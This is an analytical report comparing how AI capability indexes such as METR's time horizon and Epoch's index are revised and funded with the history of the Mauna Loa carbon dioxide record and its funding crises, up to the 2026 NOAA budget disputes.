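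Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, running a fixed set of tests on each model and taking a weighted average of the scores. Version 4.0, from January 2026, had ten tests in four equally weighted groups: agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. It replaced three tests that leading models had nearly mastered with three harder ones. The top score fell from 73 to about 50 because the index had changed.

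Replacing a few tests with harder ones can produce a drop of that size. In an index of ten equally weighted tests, a model's score falls by 7.5 points if a test on which it scores 95 is replaced by one on which it scores 20. Three such replacements lower the score by 22.5 points.

### Revising a test and revising a gas scale

| Series | What happens when tests change | What happens to earlier scores |
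|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR adds, removes and corrects tasks | METR reruns some models and keeps old estimates for a few others |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch refits all capabilities and difficulties together | Any model's score can change, even if it never took the new test |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis issues a new version | An older model needs runs on the added tests to get a comparable score |

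When NOAA corrected its carbon dioxide scale, it could recalculate old readings from stored instrument signals. METR made a similar correction in March 2026. Its fitting software had penalized steep curves, which flattened the curves and inflated the strongest models' time horizons. METR removed the penalty and refitted the stored results, and recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%.

When METR changes the tasks, however, it has to run the models again, because stored results can't show how a model would have done on a task it never tried. It can do this only while the developer keeps the model available. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR re-estimated 14 of 33 models. Some of the others had been withdrawn from public use, some needed major changes to the testing software, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

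When METR changed the software that runs its tests, it tested some models on both the old and new systems, much as Scripps ran its old and new gas analyzers side by side. Three models tested on the new tasks had nearly the same horizons under both systems. For o3, the horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. The differences were larger on the original tasks, where o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software. Still, METR could attribute most of the January revision to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

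No equation like NOAA's could convert old time horizons into new ones, because the size of the revision depends on which tasks suit a particular model. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's, which was already much longer, by 11%.

More fundamentally, NOAA was correcting its estimates of a fixed quantity, the number of carbon dioxide molecules in a cylinder, so it could check the correction by a second method. METR believes its January tasks are better than the old ones, and accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" to use them. A second method can't show which set of tasks gives the true horizon, because the tasks define the horizon.

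Each refit of the Epoch index puts every model on the same scale, so the scores in a downloaded copy can be compared with one another. A refit can also change a model's score, so a score quoted last year may not match the one for the same model today.

### The missing unit

A rise in carbon dioxide from 320 to 330 ppm adds the same number of molecules per million as a rise from 420 to 430. Nobody has shown that equal steps on an AI scale are equal gains in ability. So a user can trust a chart to rank models but not to show whether progress is speeding up, because the same progress can appear as a straight line on one scale and a rising curve on another.

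How large an advance in time horizon looks depends on the scale. The horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released 2.5 months later. Measured in hours, that is a bigger advance than all previous models had made together. On METR's logarithmic scale, it is a little more than one doubling, the same as going from 5 minutes to 12. The data alone can't show which description is right.

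Part of the exponential trend also comes from the range of task lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, argues that a model's plain accuracy, combined with the logistic curve, is enough to give a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The tasks run from one second to about 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings. If METR had spread its 228 tasks evenly across those doublings, each would contain about 14 tasks. A developer whose models mastered 14 more tasks every few months would then see the horizon double each time, even though the score rose at a steady rate.

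Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models, allowing the relation between task length and difficulty to curve to fit the data. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

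That flat stretch probably accounts for some of the acceleration in 2024. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and most of that elevenfold gain was across the flat stretch. A year later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The flat stretch can't explain this further gain of about twelvefold, which was entirely above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

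Capability indexes have a less visible version of the same problem. On the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a test counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. Those steps are equal because of the curve's shape, which Epoch assumes is basically the same for every test. Test designers also choose questions to suit the models of their day. If tests written after 2024 covered a narrower range of difficulty, a small gain in ability could take a model from a low score to a high one. Epoch's α is meant to correct for this, but the correction is right only if the assumed shape is. Since the Epoch index and the time horizon use the same kind of curve, and both rely heavily on tests with answers a computer can check, an acceleration that appears in both could come partly from the tests.

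In April 2026, Epoch AI looked directly for acceleration in four measures of AI capability: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score on mathematics tests, and a score on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, and checked how well each curve predicted later results held back from the fitting.

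Progress on the first three measures had sped up. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and another for reasoning models that started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch declined to give an exact growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

The WeirdML result is useful evidence in the dispute over units because the score didn't accelerate, even though Epoch built it with the same kind of logistic equation. The equation therefore doesn't create acceleration by itself. The difference must come from the tests, from how developers train their models, or from chance. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before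 reasoning models. It points out that the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier, so the speedup may not extend to other work.

A check on METR's human times also suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short and the growth rate would be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

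### Horizons at work

AI time horizons are much shorter on office work than on test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared test-based horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the test-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those test-based horizons come from converting Epoch index scores into hours, not from METR's own measurements, so they carry the uncertainties of both scales. The gap may also depend partly on whose working time is used to define a task's length. If OpenAI's task lengths assume a researcher who knows the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found between maintainers and contractors would explain a good part of the gap, but models would still be roughly two to seven times less capable on office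 tasks than on the test tasks.

Epoch has compared its index with its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

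## Who has paid for the carbon dioxide record since the 1950s

The carbon dioxide record has never had a permanent source of money. The Scripps program has relied mostly on grants that last a few years each, and it nearly ended in 1958, 1963, 1981 and 2013. NOAA pays for its own program from its yearly budget, which looked safer than relying on grants until 2025, when the White House proposed closing the laboratory that does the work.

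### Smog, bombs and the International Geophysical Year

Car and oil companies paid for some of Charles David Keeling's earliest measurements. In 1953 they created the Southern California Air Pollution Foundation to study smog in Los Angeles. A year later Samuel Epstein, who directed Keeling's research at the California Institute of Technology, asked the foundation to fund a survey of carbon dioxide around California. In his application he mentioned evidence from tree rings that burning fossil fuels was adding carbon dioxide to the air, and said the change might one day matter to civilization. The foundation agreed to pay, but the American Institute of Physics doubts that this remark much influenced the decision, because the greenhouse effect then seemed obscure and remote. Keeling also had a contract from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to know about isotopes in the air, particularly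 those from its own bomb tests.

The International Geophysical Year, an 18-month research program in 1957 and 1958, brought much larger sums. Scientists from 67 nations planned studies for it, on subjects from glaciers to cosmic rays. Governments supported it partly in a spirit of cooperation and partly to get geophysical data for military use. Carbon dioxide was a low priority, but there was enough money for Harry Wexler of the Weather Bureau to find some for Keeling's infrared analyzers. The Weather Bureau and the National Bureau of Standards shared the cost of the Mauna Loa Observatory, the armed forces helped with its road, and the Navy supported the work in Antarctica. None of these sponsors had planned to fund a record lasting decades.

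By November 1958, eight months after the first readings at Mauna Loa, Keeling's funding was running out. Hans Suess, a colleague at Scripps, asked Roger Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 that the Geophysical Year had set aside for Suess's work on carbon-14. Suess then asked the Atomic Energy Commission to fund his laboratory. Suess and Revelle could arrange this themselves because agencies at the time largely let researchers spend grants as they saw fit.

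### The cuts of 1963 and the gap of 1964

Grants from the National Science Foundation kept the measurements going, and in 1960 Keeling published the first evidence that atmospheric carbon dioxide was rising. Congress then cut the federal budget. The Weather Bureau had to stop funding research not directly related to forecasting, and Keeling gave up the expensive Antarctic part of the monitoring. At one point the staff at Mauna Loa heard that the whole observatory would probably close.

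The carbon dioxide program needed roughly $100,000 a year, or about $760,000 in 2013 dollars. Keeling persuaded the National Science Foundation to provide enough to continue. He wrote in his 1998 autobiography that the episode taught him such records "have no particular priority in the funding world", according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close*.

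The money did not come in time to prevent the gap in spring 1964. Scripps Institution of Oceanography blames budget cuts and says the program shut down for a period. According to the American Institute of Physics, the analyzer broke down despite long hours of work by the observatory's staff, and Keeling used the failure to argue for a full-time technician. The two accounts are compatible, since the program couldn't afford to hire anyone to look after such a delicate instrument.

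A year later, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended monitoring carbon dioxide for at least several more decades. This high-level support secured only the bare minimum of funds for the next few years, and by 1970 severe cuts threatened the program again.

### NOAA takes over the observatory

The environmental movement helped where the advisory panel had not. In the early 1970s, officials created a budget category called "Global Monitoring of Climatic Change", and its funding doubled twice between 1971 and 1975. In 1973, a unit of NOAA took over running and maintaining the Mauna Loa Observatory, which was again at risk of closing.

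Even then, carbon dioxide measurements had no separate budget. The money came from an account for "inadvertent climate modification", which fell under NOAA's responsibility for air quality. The office in charge grew out of one the Weather Bureau set up in 1948 to track radioactive fallout.

Keeling's group now had two main federal sponsors. NOAA provided the station, transport and help from its staff, while the National Science Foundation paid for research at Scripps. In a 1976 paper that established the long-term rise beyond doubt, the group acknowledged six grants from the foundation. Keeling also got some money from the United Nations Environment Programme. The university supported the work too, drawing on the State of California, private donors, endowments and federal grants. Scientific papers seldom acknowledge that kind of support, but it can provide a salary and a laboratory when a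 researcher's grant lapses.

### Why funders disliked "routine monitoring"

The National Science Foundation existed to fund groundbreaking research, and its officials wanted results that leading journals would publish. Measuring the same gas at the same place every year reminded them of an older, discredited climatology that mostly compiled statistics. In 1979, one reviewer compared carbon dioxide monitoring to motherhood, said monitoring was even more expensive, and grudgingly supported a proposal from Keeling.

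Other scientists had similar doubts. In Inside Climate News' *Global Scientists Anticipate Less Reliance on the US in Future Carbon Monitoring*, Ralph Keeling recalled that once the rise was clear, his father's peers told his father that he had made his point and should move on. Will Happer, a physicist who believes that more carbon dioxide is a good thing but supports long-term measurement of it, described a similar reaction in Congress. In a 2017 interview reproduced in Revkin's *A Vital Challenge*, he said that members of Congress, when asked to continue an old series of measurements, reply, "Aren't you finished yet?"

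The officials had a reasonable case. Anyone who knew the curve in 1979 could have predicted the next year's average to within about 1 ppm. A program manager with a fixed budget had to weigh one more year of a familiar trend against an experiment with an unpredictable result, and most of the benefit of the extra year would go to other people, decades later.

A grant decision covers only a few years, so it is a bad way to value a long record. Each year's data seem dispensable, but if every manager acts on that judgment, there will be no record. The loss is also permanent. In Ralph Keeling's words, "A measurement not made is a measurement never made," whereas a postponed laboratory experiment can still be run later.

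Sometimes the next year's reading is a surprise too. The global average rose by 3.5 ppm from 2023 to 2024, which the earlier measurements show was the largest annual increase since 1958. The World Meteorological Organization thinks this was probably because drought and fires in the Amazon and southern Africa left forests less able to absorb carbon dioxide. If forests keep absorbing less, controlling climate change will be harder than governments expect.

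The sponsors demanded two discoveries a year to make monitoring look like research. The quota was ill-suited to monitoring, because a long record yields discoveries only after many years of measurement. Scripps singles out two of Keeling's later findings: that land in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics was absorbing more carbon dioxide than expected, and that the growing season there had lengthened. He published them in 1995 and 1996, after nearly four decades of readings. A manager who enforced the quota in the 1970s would have ended the program before it could produce either finding.

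Keeling kept asking for more money to improve his measurements and complained angrily when he didn't get it, and some officials would have liked to continue the monitoring without him. Revelle described him as "a peculiar guy" who wanted the greatest possible precision. The people funding him may well have wondered whether they needed that much.

### The rescue of 1981

David Slade, a manager at the federal energy research agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy, took more interest in carbon dioxide than almost any other official. He planned a program on the greenhouse effect costing $20 million to $30 million a year. A global monitoring network would take about $200,000 of that, or at most 1%. From 1977 to 1980 his budget doubled three times. But much of the money only moved from one agency to another, and Keeling still depended on small contributions from several of them.

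In 1978 Congress made NOAA, rather than the Department of Energy, responsible for a national climate program. NOAA's officials were tired of Keeling's demands and wanted to run the monitoring their own way. The National Science Foundation had meanwhile decided to stop funding his "routine" measurements. At the start of 1981 he seemed to have run out of sponsors.

The director of Scripps appealed personally to Edward Frieman, the Department of Energy's head of research, who agreed to pay. Within months, the new Reagan administration announced that the department would stop funding carbon dioxide monitoring altogether, and it removed Slade from his post. Representative Al Gore held a hearing in March 1981 at which scientists, including Revelle, defended the work. The press coverage embarrassed the administration, which let the monitoring continue but ended the rest of Slade's research program.

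The Department of Energy then tried to persuade NOAA to take over Keeling's work. NOAA was short of money too, and after months of negotiation it took on some of the administration while the department continued to pay. Scripps Institution of Oceanography credits the department with saving the program, but also describes the three agencies' joint effort in the early 1980s to put all carbon dioxide measurements under NOAA's control as the most serious threat Keeling faced. Until then, he could take a proposal that one agency had refused to another, but he had fewer alternatives once the agencies coordinated their plans.

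In 1982 Keeling's team also received an unexpected grant from the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund. The institute's leaders recognized that they needed to understand the greenhouse effect better. The grant alone does not show whether a sponsor with so much at stake could have influenced the readings. The Department of Energy remained the main supporter of the day-to-day measurements.

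### The crisis of 2013

The carbon dioxide record was famous when Ralph Keeling took it over, but its funding was insecure. In 2008 he wrote that the program still survived "one grant at a time" and that a single economic downturn might interrupt the record.

Until about 2010 the program received around $700,000 a year from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy combined, close to its 1963 cost after adjusting for inflation. Then the foundation stopped paying. Keeling cut staff and reduced the budget to about $350,000, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, a report first published in *Nature* in November 2013. At the time, his latest application to the Department of Energy was still pending, and he was running the program on spare funds. The American Institute of Physics says that all these funding disputes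 were over barely $200,000 a year. That is consistent with Slade's plan for a network in the late 1970s but well below Keeling's own figures for 2010 and 2013.

Scripps appealed to the public for money in July 2013 and, after a weak response, turned to Twitter in October. The campaign eventually raised about $20,000, enough for roughly three weeks of the reduced budget. The money kept staff on the payroll through some months in early 2014 when funds were short, and the publicity helped attract larger donors.

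Jim Butler, who ran NOAA's monitoring division, said that NOAA could not simply absorb the Scripps stations because the value of having two networks lay in their independence. He also had no money to spare, as his budget had fallen by 12% since 2011 and NOAA had already closed ten monitoring sites.

For a time, it seemed that private business might rescue the record. Earth Networks, a company in Maryland, put one of its sensors at Mauna Loa to reduce Scripps's costs. It had announced a worldwide network of 100 greenhouse gas stations in 2011, but two years later it was running 25 and had almost no customers. Few companies had a reason to buy the readings because American climate regulation had stalled.

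In September 2014 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy, pledged $500,000 over five years, as Scientific American's *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation* reported. The $100,000 a year was less than a third of the reduced budget. The money let the laboratory start analyzing a backlog of stored air samples, whose carbon isotopes help show how much of the carbon dioxide comes from human activity. The Schmidts gave again in 2020. Before the first gift, Ralph Keeling had predicted that a private donor would want to see stable government support before committing. If he was right about donors in general, private gifts are more likely to supplement public money than to replace it.

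Ralph Keeling has since started the Keeling Curve Foundation, which promotes long-term records of the atmosphere, the oceans and the land. Revkin, who has advised it informally, describes it as a response to inconsistent federal support. Its purpose is much broader than funding the carbon dioxide record, and Keeling has recruited scientists from other fields who have the same trouble competing for grants to maintain their records.

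### How the program kept finding money

Whenever one sponsor withdrew, Keeling or his allies found another. Suess could give up his Geophysical Year money in 1958 because the Atomic Energy Commission was willing to support his own work. The National Science Foundation provided money when the Weather Bureau couldn't, and the Department of Energy did so when the foundation lost interest. This worked because the sponsors had different reasons for paying. An energy department worried about the future of coal could fund the record in the same year that a science foundation looking for novelty declined to.

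Scripps argues that a university is a good home for such a program because it can take money from many sources. A government laboratory usually can't approach a rival agency, an industry group and a billionaire in turn. Scripps has an obvious interest in this argument, and NOAA's record weakens it a little, since NOAA ran a larger network for decades over the same period without having to ask the public to fund salaries. A university program may be better able to survive a bad year, but it is much less clear that grants are a good way to fund it in ordinary years, given how much time the Keelings spent applying for them.

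NOAA's program on the mountain also helped. NOAA maintained the observatory that Scripps used, and either program could have continued the series if the other had lost its funding. In 2013, however, both were short of money at the same time.

The low cost of the work also helped the record survive. In 1958 a colleague's $10,000 was enough to keep it going, and in 2014 a donor could help substantially with $100,000 a year. A satellite program that lost its budget could not have survived on such sums.

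None of this would have been enough without people who refused to let the measurements stop. Sundquist and Keeling name Charles David Keeling's tenacity over funding as one of the three themes of his career. Ralph Keeling, the second author, is his son and not a neutral judge, but the American Institute of Physics reaches much the same view. Wexler, Suess and Frieman each made a decision they could easily have avoided at a critical moment. Funders can't plan on having such people. Other important series stopped when their money ran out, and few people now write about them, so the survival of this one is a poor guide to how well the system works.

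### The budget disputes of 2025 and 2026

In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration's budget director, Russell Vought, outlined a plan for NOAA to keep forecasting the weather but stop doing climate research. The formal proposal for fiscal year 2026 followed in May and would have eliminated NOAA's research office, including the Global Monitoring Laboratory and its observatories. The administration expected to save $102.3 million and cut 216 positions by closing NOAA's climate laboratories and the university institutes that work with them.

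Vought's stated aim was a leaner agency without activities that "do not warrant a Federal role". Project 2025, a conservative policy plan he helped write, had also attacked the research itself, calling the research office a source of "climate alarmism" and recommending disbanding most of its climate work. Franklin Nutter, then president of the Reinsurance Association of America, replied that the data were factual and that insurers used them to price risks and decide where to offer coverage.

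Congress refused to close NOAA's research office. Members of both parties objected, partly because NOAA's research supports jobs in states such as Oklahoma, Alabama and Florida. In January 2026, the Oregon television station KTVZ reported that Congress was on track to give the office $634 million, although the White House had requested no money for it. The final law kept the office but moved some of its programs to the National Weather Service, as the administration had requested.

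A laboratory may not receive all the money Congress appropriates for it. In August 2025 a White House spending plan put spending on NOAA's climate research 25% below what Congress had appropriated for fiscal 2025. In April 2026, months after Congress had rejected the proposed closure, a pause in federal grants led to furloughs at the Global Monitoring Laboratory. Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* reports that the government released the funds on April 16 and staff returned to work. The pause probably led to furloughs because University of Colorado employees do part of the laboratory's work.

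By then the administration had again proposed eliminating the research office, this time for fiscal 2027. At a hearing that month, NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, told members of Congress that the agency would move much of its internal research to other offices and that the cuts would fall mainly on outside researchers. His description is hard to reconcile with the budget request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026), some programs would move, but funding for climate research, laboratories and the university institutes would end. The Global Monitoring Laboratory and the Mauna Loa Observatory would both lose their funding.

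The House Appropriations Committee approved its own version in May by 32 votes to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. The committee's bill would keep the research office but cut its funding by 2%, and would forbid NOAA to close its laboratories. Picon (2026), in *House panel OKs funding bill with NOAA, science cuts*, describes the bill as slashing climate research. Both accounts can be right, because a small cut to the whole office can include a larger percentage cut to one part of it. Dissenting committee members objected specifically to lower funding for the climate laboratories.

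Congress had not finished its work on the budget by the start of the fiscal year. On September 1 it had passed a stopgap measure to fund the government through December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft bill that gives NOAA $6.2 billion. *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (Gerard, 2026) reports that the draft again rejects closing the research office and funds most of the office's programs at the same level or slightly above. The committee marked the text as a draft for its own use (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), so members still had to vote on it before it could go to the full Senate, the House and the president.

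| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| White House request | Eliminate the research office | Eliminate the research office |
| House committee | Small cut to NOAA; keep the laboratories open | 2% cut to the research office; keep the laboratories open |
| Senate committee | Maintain NOAA's funding | Draft keeps the office, with funding flat or slightly higher |
| Outcome | Congress kept the office and moved some programs | Undecided on December 5, 2026 |

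Committees in both chambers have now rejected the closure two years in a row, so it is unlikely to become law for 2027. The greater risk may be a gradual loss of staff. The Congressional Research Service reports that NOAA's full-time positions fell about 10%, from more than 12,200 in fiscal 2024 to just over 11,000 in fiscal 2026. If a smaller staff repairs a pump late or measures the reference gases less often, outsiders will find that much harder to notice than a laboratory closing.

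The program's earlier ways of finding money may not work as well now. Ralph Keeling told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that the National Science Foundation was a safety net when the Weather Bureau's money ran out in 1963. In 2025 the administration proposed cuts to the foundation, NASA and NOAA at the same time. Several funders protect a program only if they don't all withdraw for the same reason, and most of this program's funders have been parts of one government. A private donor might save the Scripps measurements, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but NOAA's observatories and calibration work cost far more.

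### What other countries plan if the United States withdraws

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) calculates the global average carbon dioxide level from 179 stations, and NOAA provides 40% of the observations. In 2025, scientists outside the United States started planning for a smaller American role. Oksana Tarasova, a senior scientific officer at the WMO, told Inside Climate News that discussions were under way with scientists in China, Australia, New Zealand and the European Union.

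If the United States stopped measuring carbon dioxide, Europe could contribute the most right away. The Integrated Carbon Observation System, which 16 European states support, measures greenhouse gases across the continent. Its director general, Werner Kutsch, said that if that happened, there would still be "38 Mauna Loas in Europe".

Those stations could show that carbon dioxide was still rising, but they couldn't extend the Mauna Loa series, which began in 1958, because they sample different air. They would also leave large gaps in coverage elsewhere, because NOAA's stations reach from northern Alaska to the South Pole.

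NOAA's calibration work would be harder to replace than its stations. Laboratories in other countries tie their readings to NOAA's reference gases, and Tarasova said that without them "we don't have an anchor". She thinks a rich donor could pay for a new calibration laboratory but not for 30 years of experience in maintaining a standard. Scripps has its own scale and did this job for the world until 1995, so a successor would not have to start from nothing. But Scripps would need more staff and money to take the job back, and it has usually lacked both.

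Tarasova hopes for an orderly transition and regrets that the organization didn't build in a backup much earlier. A new laboratory would have to start work while NOAA's is still open, because both would need to measure the same cylinders, probably for several years, to find out how far their scales differ.

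## Who pays for the AI trackers, and what happens when a sponsor leaves

Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025, about seven times what the Scripps carbon dioxide program received each year before its funding collapsed. The best-known AI trackers have more money than Scripps ever had for measuring carbon dioxide, but they have had it for only a few years, and Epoch gets nearly all its donations from one grantmaker.

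### Epoch AI's main donor

Epoch AI's *Funders* publicly lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022. The largest is a $22,732,096 grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in October 2026. The table adds up each donor's gifts.

| Donor | Gifts | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 9 | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2 | $646,000 | 1.3% |
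| Jaan Tallinn | 1 | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | 1 | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 1 | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | 2 | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | 1 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | 1 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 1 | Not stated | – |
| All stated amounts | 18 | $50,056,707 | 100% |

Coefficient Giving's share is therefore about 96%. The October grant is nearly half of the total, but without it the share would still be 92%.

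These shares cover only donations. Epoch also earns income by selling research to governments, investors and some AI developers. It doesn't publish what each client paid, and it may omit contracts under $30,000. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants would, and puts any profit into its public research.

Epoch AI raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, which implies a total of about $17.7 million for the two years. Its listed donations for the same period come to $14.2 million. The other $3.5 million, about a fifth of the total, must have come mostly from fees for paid work, small gifts and the Schmidt Sciences grant, unless Epoch counted some donations in a different year from the one on its list. On this rough estimate, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of Epoch's income in 2024 and 2025. That is lower than 96%, but Epoch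 would still have to shrink drastically without the money.

The October grant may have to last several years, though Epoch doesn't say how many. At the 2025 rate of spending, it would last four and a half years. But spending grew 70% in 2025, and if that growth continued, the grant would cover all of Epoch's spending for only about 16 months from January 2027. Coefficient Giving made its earlier grants for general support about once a year, so Epoch has often had to persuade the same funder again.

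Other donors could not fill the gap quickly. All their listed gifts since 2022 would cover about five months at the 2025 rate of spending. In January 2026, Epoch appealed for $3 million and said it could use another $10 million. By October, Coefficient Giving had added $26.1 million in three grants. The only other listed gifts that year were two from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, worth $646,000.

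Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch's work. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its grants on AI policy, has said that the timing of future AI advances is central to its strategy and that its analysis often uses Epoch's estimates. A funder that acts on the numbers has good reason to want them accurate. It also has its own view of how important AI is, and if Epoch's charts showed a long slowdown, it might spend less on AI, including on the charts themselves.

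Epoch partly protects itself by investing some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly and its work matters most. If those stocks crashed, donors who made their fortunes in technology would probably give less at the same time, and investment firms would probably stop buying research.

### METR's donors and its rules

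METR has published less about the size of its gifts but names more donors. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, in which donors such as the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott choose projects to fund together. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

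METR's other named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also receives money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. It doesn't state how much each gave, so outsiders can't calculate how much it depends on the largest donor.

METR's tax filing shows that it depends almost entirely on donations. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* reports revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, with 99.7% from donations and the rest from investment income. METR spent $8.2 million that year and ended it with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. The Audacious money alone would have paid for about two years at that rate.

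METR has not accepted payment from AI companies, though it uses their models for free and would need more money if they began charging. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot accept donations from employees of the leading AI developers, or donations made at their direction. Its rule was looser in an earlier fundraising appeal, in which its chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

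The stricter rule protects METR's reputation but limits what it can raise from employees of AI companies, who are among the people most likely to understand its work and many of whom have become rich. Barnes also explained that METR competes with those companies for researchers and that their "skyrocketing" pay limits whom it can hire. Scripps never had to compete with the oil industry's pay to find someone to run a gas analyzer. Salaries made up about half of METR's spending in 2024, so a boom in AI can hurt METR even when no donor leaves, because the same gift pays for fewer people.

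### The AI Index's partners

Some supporters of the AI Index give money and others give data. Stanford HAI says it "relies on philanthropic support" and invites gifts to the institute, including for the Index. The Index's page doesn't list its budget, but with two staff members and a few affiliated researchers, the Index probably costs far less than Epoch or METR.

Technology companies have supported the AI Index from the start. Stanford News reported that AI100, Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, a Chinese news app, funded the first edition. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife, Mary, had endowed AI100. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) lists the corporate sponsors as Google, Microsoft and ByteDance, which owns Toutiao.

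Stanford HAI displays the 2026 edition's supporting partners as logos. A wiki by Business Data Solutions, which is unaffiliated with Stanford, identifies them as Google, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the National Science Foundation, the data company Quid and the consulting firm Infosys. The wiki is a weak source. For example, it says Schmidt Sciences helped with the medicine chapter, while Stanford HAI says it was the science chapter. Anyone relying on the list should check it against the logos in the report.

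If the list is right, the Index has already survived the loss of two of its first sponsors, since Google appears in both years but Microsoft and ByteDance appear only in 2017. Microsoft still contributes indirectly because it owns LinkedIn and GitHub, which supply data. Losing a data supplier like these could do more damage than losing a sponsor, because another donor could replace Google's funding but not LinkedIn's data.

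The host institution also raises its own corporate money. Stanford HAI (2025) reported that its industry programs secured more than $12 million for research projects and collaborations in the 2024–25 academic year. The institute also planned to combine with Stanford Data Science into a single institute. A small program inside a large institute is unlikely to miss payroll when one partner leaves, but its future depends on whether the institute's leaders want to keep it.

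Customers and investors fund Artificial Analysis. As a private company, it doesn't file the public tax return that an American charity does, so outsiders know less about its income than about METR's. Its free rankings advertise it to potential customers, which gives it a good commercial reason to keep them current. It would lose that reason if its customers left, or if someone bought the company and wanted its staff for other work.

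### Trackers that stopped

Several AI trackers have already closed or stopped updating. They were not all short of money, and in most cases somebody kept the data.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, started one of the first AI trackers. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) collected AI systems' best results on tests of vision, translation, speech recognition, games and other skills. It merged several older collections, including one by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $199,000 for "preliminary work" on policy questions about AI progress, led by Peter Eckersley. In 2017, the EFF was also one of the AI Index's first data suppliers.

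The project was active only during 2017. The EFF keeps the page online with a warning that it is out of date, but doesn't say why the project stopped. Eckersley and Nasser wrote in *AI metrics*, the project's code repository, that there were "a tiny number of us" and that they hoped volunteers and other organizations would make it self-sustaining. They also admitted that for roughly the first 100 entries, they hadn't carefully checked which version of a paper first reported the result.

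Eckersley became director of research at the Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies and nonprofits, in September 2018 (Partnership on AI, 2018). The updates had stopped months earlier, so his departure can't have caused the halt, though it made a revival less likely. The most plausible explanation is that the project had only a small grant for preliminary work, and nobody had arranged funding for a second year. The data remained available as a file that anyone could download and extend.

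Papers with Code lasted much longer. It was a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked their results on standard tests. Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) described it as a community resource that had joined Facebook AI, now part of Meta, in December 2019. According to Coursera, one of the site's creators counted 1,500 leaderboards on it, and the site shut down in July 2025.

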